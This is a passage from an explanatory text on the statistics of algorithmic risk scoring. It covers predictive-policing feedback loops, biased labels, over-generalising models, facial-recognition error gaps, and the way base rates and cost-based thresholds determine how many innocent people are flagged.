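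Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why the loop occurs. Picture an urn with red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts, A and B. Each morning somebody draws a ball, sends the only officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. With n balls of a district's colour in the urn and a chance λ of finding crime on a visit there, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

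n(A) × λ(A) / [n(A) × λ(A) + n(B) × λ(B)]

The number of balls, which reflects past patrols, counts for as much as the crime rate. An officer who spends nine days in ten in A will make nine-tenths of their crime records there even if both districts have the same crime rate. If the rates are exactly equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer should spend about 52 per cent of days in the higher-crime district, but in the model that district's share climbs towards 100 per cent.

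Reports from residents dampen the feedback loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 per cent of officers to the district with more drug use. The urn model sent all of them there when it used only officers' discoveries. When discoveries and accurate residents' reports have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives about 60 per cent, which is only slightly too high. This partly supports PredPol's point about burglary and car theft, which victims often report. But when the researchers simulated PredPol's own algorithm instead of the urn, it remained prone to the loop even with many reports from residents.

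They also proposed discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If the police visit one district 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the operator discards 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover in the first and 10 per cent of those in the second. In simulation, this brought patrols back to about the right proportions. The method assumes that officers and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, so it doesn't correct for biased searches or for neighbourhoods that don't call the police.

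The effect in real cities is less clear. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments and found that the predictions fell more often on areas with more Black and Latino residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in the predicted areas were about as frequent on days with a prediction as on days without one. The predictions seem to have followed existing patrol patterns, and nobody has used these data to show that the predictions made those patterns worse. Most departments would not say how officers used the predictions. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Oakland's council banned predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

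### The Surveillance Ceiling

Unequal policing distorts the inputs as well as the labels, since many risk scores count earlier arrests, pending charges and missed court dates. Pollanen proved that extra records of this kind among a group's innocent members limit how precise such a score can be for that group. He calls this limit the Surveillance Ceiling.

His model has two groups with the same base rate of violent reoffending. The tool checks a list of yes-or-no risk markers and flags anyone who has at least a certain number of them. People who will reoffend have each marker with the same probability in both groups, so the tool's sensitivity is the same for both. The only difference is that people who will not reoffend are more likely to have each marker if they are in the more heavily policed group, because police stop, charge and arrest them more often.

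When a flag requires several markers at once, a modest difference between groups in how common each marker is becomes a large difference in how often people are flagged. Suppose an innocent person has each marker with a probability of 15 per cent in one group and 35 per cent in the other, and that the markers occur independently. The chance of having three particular markers is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3 per cent, in the first group and about 4.3 per cent in the second. An innocent person in the second group is therefore nearly 13 times as likely to have all three, although each marker is only a little over twice as common there.

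Pollanen's theorem extends this to long lists. If the threshold is a fixed share θ of the markers, higher than their frequency p among innocent people in either group, the ratio between the two false positive rates grows exponentially with the length of the list. For independent markers, the false positive rate in each group shrinks at a speed set by

D = θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − p)]

and the ratio grows with the difference between the two values of D. With a threshold of 60 per cent and marker frequencies of 15 and 35 per cent, D is about 0.53 and 0.13, so in the long run each further marker multiplies the ratio by roughly 1.5. Adding more items of the same kind to the checklist therefore makes the tool more selective in both groups, but it widens the relative gap between them.

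His worked example has ten moderately correlated markers and a base rate of 3 per cent.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people with each marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

Out of 10,000 people in each group, 300 will reoffend violently, and the tool flags about 187 of them. It also flags about 107 people who will not reoffend violently in the less policed group, and about 1,436 in the more policed group. A judge who trusted the flag equally in both groups would be right about most flagged defendants from the less policed group but wrong about nearly nine in ten from the more policed group. Raising the threshold for the more policed group would help somewhat, but the best precision achievable for that group would still be no higher than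 the other group's, and generally lower.

The assumption that future offenders look alike in both groups is doubtful, since heavier policing should add to their records too. Pollanen tried a version in which future offenders had a 75 per cent chance of having each marker in the more policed group and a 68 per cent chance in the other. Sensitivity in the more policed group rose to about 72 per cent, and the gap in precision narrowed from about sixfold to fivefold. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the size depends heavily on the 15 and 35 per cent figures, which are invented, and because real tools give markers different weights.

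Pollanen then looked for the same pattern in the COMPAS scores of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the data behind a long dispute about racial bias. Black defendants had 3.54 risk factors on average and white defendants 1.96, a ratio of 1.8. Among defendants whom police did not rearrest for a violent offence, COMPAS had flagged 14.2 per cent of Black defendants and 4.9 per cent of white defendants, a ratio of 2.9. The false positive rates differed proportionally more than the average numbers of risk factors, as the theorem predicts.

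This does not show that policing caused the difference, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the extra risk factors, and the data cannot separate heavier policing from differences in conduct. The outcome is a new arrest, which also depends on where the police are. People who commit a violent crime and are never caught are counted as innocent, and they may be more common in the less policed group. Pollanen calls the comparison illustrative.

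### Testing the labels and the target

The most direct check on skewed labels is to investigate a random sample of people, regardless of their risk score. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate other targets for tax audits only because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers for research. Random selection removes the distortion from checking some groups more than others, and it shows outcomes for people the system would never have flagged. It suits tax and benefits, where errors are fairly common, but works poorly when cases are very rare. If one traveller in 100,000 were a terrorist, a random sample of 10,000 travellers would probably contain none.

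Amnesty International objects to treating a random sample as the truth. Random sampling changes who gets checked, but inspectors still decide what counts as a violation, and they cannot easily tell fraud from a mistake. A correlation in the sample may also reflect poverty or past discrimination, so Amnesty demands an established cause here too. Its example is the work of Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tested the criteria DUO, the student-grant agency, had used to select students for checks. Algorithm Audit answers that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk. Amnesty replies that the standard never specifies what this means.

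The DUO case supports both sides to some extent. The test found no statistical support for two of the agency's three criteria, age and type of education, and so exposed a profile that officials had never justified. The third criterion, how far students lived from their parents, did predict misuse, but that alone did not justify using it. Algorithm Audit judged it unsuitable because it was closely linked to migration background.

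A random sample is often unavailable, but Coston has proposed a test that needs only existing data. It checks whether a score predicts its stated target better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. Psychologists call this property *discriminant validity*. A depression questionnaire would lack it, for instance, if it really measured anxiety.

The analyst first uses set-aside data to convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately. For every person, the analyst then calculates a *loss*, a penalty that is small when the predicted probability was close to what happened. The test starts by assuming that the score predicts the improper outcome at least as well as the proper one, and the score passes only if the losses give strong evidence against this. A failure is inconclusive because the score may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small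 to show that it isn't.

Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, as did a version that engineers had trained specifically to hide race. COMPAS failed narrowly for race and also failed for being under 25. Coston could conclude only that the data do not rule out the possibility that COMPAS merely picks out young defendants.

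These failures need to be interpreted more cautiously than the method suggests, because the loss also depends on how common an outcome is. About 93 per cent of the law students were white. After conversion, a score containing no information would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white. Its loss would be small for nearly everyone, while its predictions of above-average grades would be no better than a coin toss. It would therefore fail the test for race without revealing anyone's race. A measure called AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the law school model, AUC was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for grades and passing the bar exam, which supports Coston's worry. For COMPAS, it was nearly equal for a new arrest (0.70)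 and being under 25 (0.69).

Even if COMPAS predicted arrests much better than it predicts age or race, arrests could still be a poor record of who commits crimes.

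## How a model generalises too far

A lender or agency may choose a sensible target, keep flawless records and still misjudge people, because a model gives the same score to everyone with the same inputs. Count an outcome as 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 if she repays. For people with identical inputs, the model's average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = spread of outcomes among these people + (score − their true average)²

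People whose records look alike go on to do different things, and no model can reduce this spread in outcomes without new inputs. The error that comes from the model itself is the squared gap between its score and the true average outcome for such people. This error grows when the model mixes unlike groups, learns from too few examples or goes out of date.

### Coarse inputs

A lender's model that uses only applicants' postcodes gives everyone in a postcode the same score. In a hypothetical postcode with 1,000 applicants, 800 have steady jobs and default at a rate of 3 per cent, and 200 have irregular work and default at 23 per cent. That makes 24 plus 46 defaults, or 70 in total, so the model gives all 1,000 people a score of 7 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone who scores 5 per cent or above, it refuses the whole postcode, including 930 people who would have repaid.

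The lender adds a question about work to its form. It then refuses only the 200 applicants with irregular work, 154 of whom would have repaid, and lends to the others, 24 of whom default. The postcode score had over-generalised to applicants with steady work.

### How far more detail helps

In 2017 a group of sociologists ran a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to test how well detailed records predict individual lives. They used data from a long-running study of more than 4,200 American families, who were interviewed six times between a child's birth and the age of 15. Researchers received the data up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers held back some of the answers to test the entries. All 160 models performed poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*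 (2025).

The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A plain regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the winner "predicted little more than the average outcome value".

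Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, therefore tested 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The procedure improved R² by a median of only 0.01 over a regression on the single best variable. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, whether the parents were married, and household income, which had an R² of 0.53.

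Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, combining interviews with 40 families from the study and a mathematical breakdown of prediction error. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For example, a death in the family when the child is twelve cannot appear in data that end at age nine, so it adds to the spread of outcomes however good the model is.

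These results do not transfer directly to credit. A lender usually looks only a year or two ahead and often has a record of the same behaviour it wants to predict. More data may also help, though Cantrell and colleagues expect diminishing returns and point out that asking the right question can matter more than including more people. They cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

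A score with a low R² can still be useful. In the postcode example, the question about work has an R² of only about 0.10, yet asking it prevents 776 people from being wrongly refused. But such a score is far too weak a basis for claiming to know what a particular person will do.

### One model for unlike groups

A model trained on a mixed population mostly learns the patterns of the largest group. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, 1,000 of them from military families. Among civilians, frequent moves often follow money trouble, but military families move because the army posts them elsewhere.

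| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, moved often | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| Military, moved often | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| All who moved often | 1,500 | 126 | 8.4% |
| Civilian, stayed put | 8,100 | 324 | 4% |
| Military, stayed put | 400 | 12 | 3% |

A model that uses only data on moves gives every frequent mover a score of 8.4 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the lender refuses 582 military borrowers who would have repaid. The model also underestimates the risk of lending to civilians who move often.

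Adding military-family status as an input may not solve this. A simple scorecard adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each trait, so it lowers the risk score of military families by the same amount whether or not they have moved. Fitted by least squares, such a scorecard puts military movers at about 5.5 per cent, still above the threshold. The builder has to let the effect of moving differ between the groups, or train a separate model for each. Some methods, such as decision trees, can find the difference without the builder specifying it, if the data includes military-family status and enough examples.

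### Calibrated on average, wrong for a subgroup

The pooled score of 8.4 per cent is nearly three times too high for military movers, even though it is perfectly calibrated overall, with 126 of the 1,500 people who receive it defaulting. It could also pass separate calibration checks for men and women if the mix of sexes were the same in both kinds of family and men and women defaulted at the same rates.

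*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard called *multicalibration*. The builder lists groups of people, which may overlap, and requires that for every listed group and every score v:

share of real cases among members of the group with score v ≈ v

The software starts with an existing score and searches for a listed group whose outcomes differ from its scores by more than a set tolerance. It moves those scores to the group's real rate and searches again. In the example, it would lower the score for military movers from 8.4 to 3 per cent and raise the score for civilian movers to 12 per cent. If a group makes up a share p of the population and its scores are off by g, correcting them reduces the average squared error by p × g². The search eventually stops because the error cannot fall below zero, and the corrected score loses essentially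 no overall accuracy.

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers only groups that are large, identifiable and listed in advance. If the lender has never recorded military service and cannot infer it from other data, the software cannot find those families. The method also does not correct biased labels, such as arrests that reflect unequal policing.

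*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes multicalibration as strong protection against "algorithmic stereotyping" but impractical for models that sort people into more than a few classes. That limit matters less for predicting default, which has only two possible outcomes. A more common obstacle is that the lender may have data on too few people in a group to know its true default rate.

### Too few examples

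If a lender has records of only 30 borrowers from a group whose true default rate is 5 per cent, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of them defaulted, which would make the group look perfectly safe. There is nearly as large a chance that three or more did, which would put the group's recorded rate at 10 per cent or higher. Two lenders could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same group by chance alone.

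Large databases have a similar problem if they contain few real cases. SKYNET, an American programme that scored people from their phone records, had only seven known examples to learn from. If half the population has a trait unrelated to terrorism, the chance that all seven cases share it is 1 in 128. Among 1,000 such traits, about eight would fit all seven cases by coincidence, and a model could treat each as a warning sign.

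Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 variables for 2,121 families. They removed the rarest traits because these produced false correlations. Even so, for 31 per cent of outcomes, the model that had looked best during selection made worse predictions than a one-variable regression that had also been a candidate.

Statisticians often respond by pulling a small group's estimate towards the average for everybody, much as the employer in Phelps's model pulls a test score towards the group average. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also brings back the pooled model's mistake. With 30 military borrowers, a lender has to accept some of one error or the other, and needs more examples to reduce both.

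### Unequal errors in police face matching

When a credit or crime score flags one group more often, its defenders can reply that the group defaults or offends more often. Face-matching software can be tested without that complication. British police use it to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The software scores each pair of faces for similarity and returns candidates above a threshold. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test.

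The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so every candidate above the threshold was a false match. Differences in crime rates between the volunteers' ethnic groups therefore could not affect the result.

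| Threshold | White volunteers | Asian volunteers | Black volunteers | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The table gives the share of these searches that returned a false match. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software then missed the true match in 13 per cent of the Black volunteers' searches that had one, compared with 9 per cent for white volunteers. The 9.9 per cent figure comes from only 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the gap is still much too large to be due to chance.

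A false match mainly threatens the person in the custody photograph, who usually belongs to the same group as the person being sought. The laboratory also calculated that if searches followed the pattern of police arrests and used a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be the subject of about 1 per cent of searches but make up 9 per cent of the top false candidates. White men would be the subject of 69 per cent of searches and make up 29 per cent of those candidates. Arrest patterns therefore affect how many people in each group face a false match, but they do not explain why a search for a Black woman produces a false match so much more often.

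The laboratory did not investigate the cause. A common explanation for such gaps is that software trained mostly on some groups' faces learns to distinguish those faces best, which would make this another case of a pooled model failing a smaller group. The gap is probably not inherent in face matching. The police were using an old version of the software, and its maker told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

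A finding of "no significant difference" between groups can also mean that a test produced too few errors to compare. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined software that scans crowds for people on a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, on the product's own scale, only three volunteers set off a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images. At 50 and below, the differences between groups were significant.

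Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In November 2026 the Home Office promised forces the replacement from 2027 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The same month, police inspectors found that the existing algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

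### When conditions change

A model that was accurate when it was trained can become inaccurate, without anyone altering it, because customers change their behaviour. Suppose that in a normal week 1,000 of a bank's customers buy groceries online for the first time, and 50 of these orders are fraudulent. The model gives each order a 5 per cent risk of fraud, and the bank blocks the card. Then a lockdown begins, and 20,000 customers place a first order in a week. Only 60 of these orders are fraudulent, a rate of 0.3 per cent, but the model still gives each one a 5 per cent risk. The number of honest customers whose cards are blocked each week rises from 950 to 19,940.

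A bank will notice false positives within days because customers complain, but prisons have to wait years. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that has scored prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. The tool predicts whether someone will return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Someone building the model in 2019 would therefore have complete outcomes only for people released by 2014.

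The researchers trained their own models and tested them on people released in 2019. Their basic points-based model wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the non-reoffenders in its training data and 43 per cent of those released in 2019. The reoffending rate had fallen from 44 per cent for the 2010–2014 releases to 29 per cent for the 2019 releases.

Changing conditions are only part of the explanation, since models usually do somewhat worse on new people. The training data also over-represented reoffenders. The researchers had added 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already reoffended, but they could not add those who had stayed out of prison, because their five years were not yet over. About 55 per cent of the training examples were therefore reoffenders. The researchers tried leaving out the recent cases, which avoided the imbalance but lowered accuracy.

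### Equally accurate models, different flags

The same records, inputs and target rarely produce a single best model. Suppose two models each misclassify 10 people out of 100. If they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about whether to flag 20 people. Statisticians call this *predictive multiplicity*. Which of those 20 are flagged depends on which model the builder happened to choose.

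Singh and Castillo measured how often similar models disagree about the Catalan prisoners. They collected 78 models with nearly the same accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, though the models gave quite different weights to the prisoners' traits. Two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen prisoner 91 per cent of the time. All 78 agreed on about 70 per cent of prisoners. Most of the scores on which models disagreed were close to the threshold.

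The Catalan models disagreed much less than they could have, because they mostly made their mistakes about the same people. If many models are each wrong about a share L of people, and their errors are spread as evenly as possible, two of them will disagree about a given person with a probability of roughly 2L(1 − L). With an error rate of 35 per cent, about that of the basic model, they would agree only 54 per cent of the time.

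Earlier studies by Marx, Calmon and Ustun and by Cooper and colleagues had found substantial disagreement on public datasets, including the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because each also had to keep error rates similar across groups and could not lower a prisoner's risk for an adverse trait. They did not find every model that met these conditions, so the true share of disputed prisoners may be higher than 30 per cent. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises work showing that conflicting predictions fall disproportionately on minority groups.

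More capable models may reduce the problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models made conflicting predictions for the same patients across several medical tasks, but that higher-capacity models were more accurate and conflicted less often. More capable models are less likely to help where the outcome is hard for any model to predict.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses the work of the legal scholar Deborah Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguish decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent from those that are arbitrary because they lack a good reason. A single model treats everyone consistently, so its flags are not arbitrary in the first sense. But if 40 of 78 equally good models flag a prisoner and 38 do not, the builder cannot give that prisoner a good reason for having picked one of the 40.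 *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when models disagree about a person in this way, they cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall. It proposes measuring the disagreement for each person.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. A prisoner is then flagged only if every model flags them. Compared with their basic model, this reduced the false positive rate among the 2019 releases from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. The average of the two error rates barely changed, so the policy works much like a higher threshold.

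## Working out how many innocent people will be flagged

Some innocent people will score above the threshold, however carefully a builder chooses the target, the records and the model. The base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate are enough to estimate how many.

### The basic calculation

A population of N people with a base rate of b contains N × b real cases and N × (1 − b) innocent people. If the sensitivity is s and the false positive rate is f, the system produces

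correct flags = N × b × s

wrong flags = N × (1 − b) × f

Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose a security agency screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its system flags 90 per cent of the plotters and only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It therefore flags 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is about 0.9 per cent.

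Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a system that caught all 100 plotters would still flag about 10,000 innocent people. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would leave 1,000 wrong flags and raise precision to 8 per cent. For half its flags to be right, the system would have to flag no more than nine innocent people in every million.

The base rate usually matters more than the quality of the test. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two uses of the same lie detector, set to catch half of all liars. If half the people tested are lying, as might be the case among criminal suspects, 81 per cent of those who fail are lying. If an agency tests its own staff and one in 1,000 is hiding a serious security breach, only 0.4 per cent of those who fail are lying. An agency can make each flag more reliable by screening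 a group in which real cases are more common. Testing fewer people without changing the base rate reduces the number of false positives but does not make any one flag more reliable.

### Many coincidences, or one very rare one

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) tests whether a system could avoid false positives by requiring many suspicious coincidences at once. Its example is an imaginary system that checks 1,000 details of each person's life, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each detail, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

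An innocent person matches five of the 1,000 details on average. About 0.023 per cent of innocent people match at least 15, so a city of a million innocent people would have about 226 false positives. The chance of matching 15 particular details is much smaller, about 3 in 10³⁵, but a person is flagged for matching any 15. This calculation assumes that matches are independent. In practice, a single trip might produce several matches, which would make high counts more common.

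DNA databases avoid the problem because chance matches are very rare. Pollanen puts the probability that an unrelated person's profile matches at about one in a trillion. At that rate, about one in a million searches of a million profiles would produce a chance match. Even if the odds were a million to one against a person's guilt before the match, they would be about a million to one in favour of it afterwards. These figures cover only coincidental matches, and the wrong person could still be accused if a laboratory mixed up two samples.

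### How strong a flag has to be

The same calculation is simpler in odds, which a flag multiplies by its likelihood ratio. In the invented case, that ratio is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900, and the odds go from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 111. A precision of a is the same as odds of a to 1 − a, so to reach it at a base rate of b a system needs

likelihood ratio ≥ a(1 − b) / [(1 − a)b]

Pollanen calls this bound the Likelihood Ratio Wall. It applies to any way of flagging people, including a judge's intuition. The table gives the likelihood ratio needed at several base rates, the last of which comes from the invented case.

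| Base rate | For 25% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 291 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.001% | 33,333 | 99,999 | 899,991 |

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. In most places, police arrest between 2 and 5 per cent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a flag for violence needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates from published studies that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6.

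His own estimate for COMPAS uses data from Broward County, where 17.3 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new violent offence. COMPAS had flagged 39.6 per cent of those defendants and 9.2 per cent of the rest. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 5.8, and a precision of 47 per cent. At the same ratio, precision would fall to 18 per cent at a base rate of 5 per cent, 12 per cent at 3 per cent and 8 per cent at 2 per cent.

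These projections assume that COMPAS separates defendants equally well when the outcome is rarer and more serious, which may not be true. Even if the ratio were twice as high, precision at a 3 per cent base rate would be only about 21 per cent.

A more serious objection is that the base rates come only from defendants whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate among all defendants would be higher and a weaker flag would be enough. Pollanen replies that even if the base rate doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, the flag would still have to reach a ratio of about 16.

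He also turns precision into a *number needed to detain*, which is 1 divided by precision. This is how many flagged people a court must hold to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it. For COMPAS it would be about 8.5 at a base rate of 3 per cent and about 12 at a base rate of 2 per cent. He wants reports to judges to give this number beside the words "high risk".

The number of people a court must jail to prevent one offence depends on how long it holds them, because a month in jail can prevent only that month's offences. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, by Stevenson and Mayson, cites a study of one widely used tool in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5 per cent chance of arrest for violence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence.

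### Why rescaling does not help and AUC misleads

If a score exaggerates risk, its developer can rescale it. Suppose only 12 per cent of defendants with a score of 30 per cent go on to commit violence. The developer can change their score to 12 per cent, which gives the judge a more accurate estimate. But if the rescaling keeps everyone in the same order and the threshold is rescaled to match, the same people are flagged as before. Sensitivity and the false positive rate, and therefore the likelihood ratio, do not change.

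Rescaling is still necessary when the base rate changes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula, which amounts to multiplying a person's odds by the ratio of the new population's odds to the old population's. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of real cases and innocent people, and the model gives someone a risk of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. In a population with a base rate of 3 per cent, those odds become 9 × 3/97, and the risk is about 22 per cent.

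Only new information about people can improve the order in which they are ranked. In the earlier lending example, correcting the scores of military families changed who got a loan because the correction used an extra fact about the applicants.

Studies of risk scores often report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent person. This probability doesn't depend on how rare real cases are. The National Research Council gives an example with an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than it expects polygraphs to achieve in practice. Suppose 20 of an agency's 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the agency sets the test to catch 16 of them. About 1,600 of the 9,980 loyal employees will also fail. An AUC of 0.90 means that, on average, 10 per cent of the loyal employees, or about 1,000 people, score higher than a given violator.

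Tools that predict violence do worse. Pollanen cites a review of 19 such tools that found a median AUC of 0.68. If a court detained only defendants with very high scores, it would miss nearly everyone who goes on to commit violence. Suppose the scores of violent and non-violent defendants follow bell curves of equal width, and the tool has an AUC of 0.70. For a flag to have a likelihood ratio of 32, the threshold would have to be so high that the tool flagged fewer than one in 40,000 of the defendants who go on to commit violence.

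### Setting the threshold from costs

Precision alone does not settle where the threshold should be, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss. For someone whose probability of being a real case is p, flagging has an average cost of (1 − p) × F and not flagging has an average cost of p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

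p > F / (F + M)

In the German credit dataset that Elkan discusses, lending to a defaulter costs the bank 5 units and refusing a good customer costs it 1 unit of lost profit. The bank should therefore refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent.

Those costs include only the bank's money. Suppose a good customer who is turned away also loses 2 units, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. F is then 3, and the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5 per cent. If the bank ignores the customer's loss, it refuses applicants with a default risk between 17 and 37.5 per cent, whom it would accept if it counted that loss. A complete account would also include the harm a default does to the borrower. If that adds 1 unit to M, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

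The formula can also show what an existing threshold implies. The bank in the first loan example refused anyone with a default risk of 5 per cent or more. That threshold makes sense only if a default costs the bank 19 times as much as turning away a good customer.

In security, M can be so large that almost any suspicion justifies a flag. In the invented case, the system's flags do more good than harm if missing a plotter is more than 111 times as bad as flagging an innocent person, assuming a flag stops the plot. Most people would accept that ratio if a flag led to a few questions, but perhaps not if it led to months in detention. If the agency considers a miss 100,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.001 per cent, which is the base rate, and the system flags everyone whose risk is above average.

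The formula also leaves out the harm done by a correct flag, though jail harms a person whether or not he would have committed a crime. Stevenson and Mayson argue that American law does not allow courts to discount this harm, because the defendant has not been convicted. On their view, detention is justified only if p multiplied by the harm of the crime exceeds the harm of the detention.

To compare the harm of jail with the harm of crime, two researchers asked people to imagine being both the prisoner and the victim. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. Jailing someone for a month would therefore be worthwhile only if it was certain to prevent a serious assault or something equally bad. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the researchers' article in The Appeal, explains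 that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50 per cent chance of committing a serious assault in that time.

No tool comes close to identifying such people. Even if the respondents had exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, detention would do four times as much harm as it prevented, at 40 months in jail for each violent offence prevented. Some of the offences prevented would be much worse than an assault, which narrows the gap. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts detain so many people because they implicitly give defendants' welfare less weight than potential victims'.

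People may also underestimate an innocent person's loss when they expect someone else to bear it. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about automated passenger screening. The researchers estimated that the public would accept a false positive rate of 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel, although a flag had the same consequences in both. They suggest that this could reflect Finns' high trust in the authorities, or difficulty considering harm to others.

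The National Research Council declined to calculate a threshold for polygraph tests by weighing the harms of false positives against those of false negatives. It saw no scientific basis for measuring espionage, ruined careers and staff morale on a single scale, and thought reasonable people could disagree about their relative importance. It still wanted officials to choose the threshold deliberately, knowing how many errors of each type to expect.

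### When a second check helps

Defenders of screening reply that this arithmetic treats a flag as a verdict, when it may only lead to a second check that takes little work. McKendrick (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* that good predictions could direct scarce investigators to the most likely threats and spare most people closer surveillance, provided the law limits what officials may do with the results. Doctors similarly use mammograms to decide who needs a biopsy.

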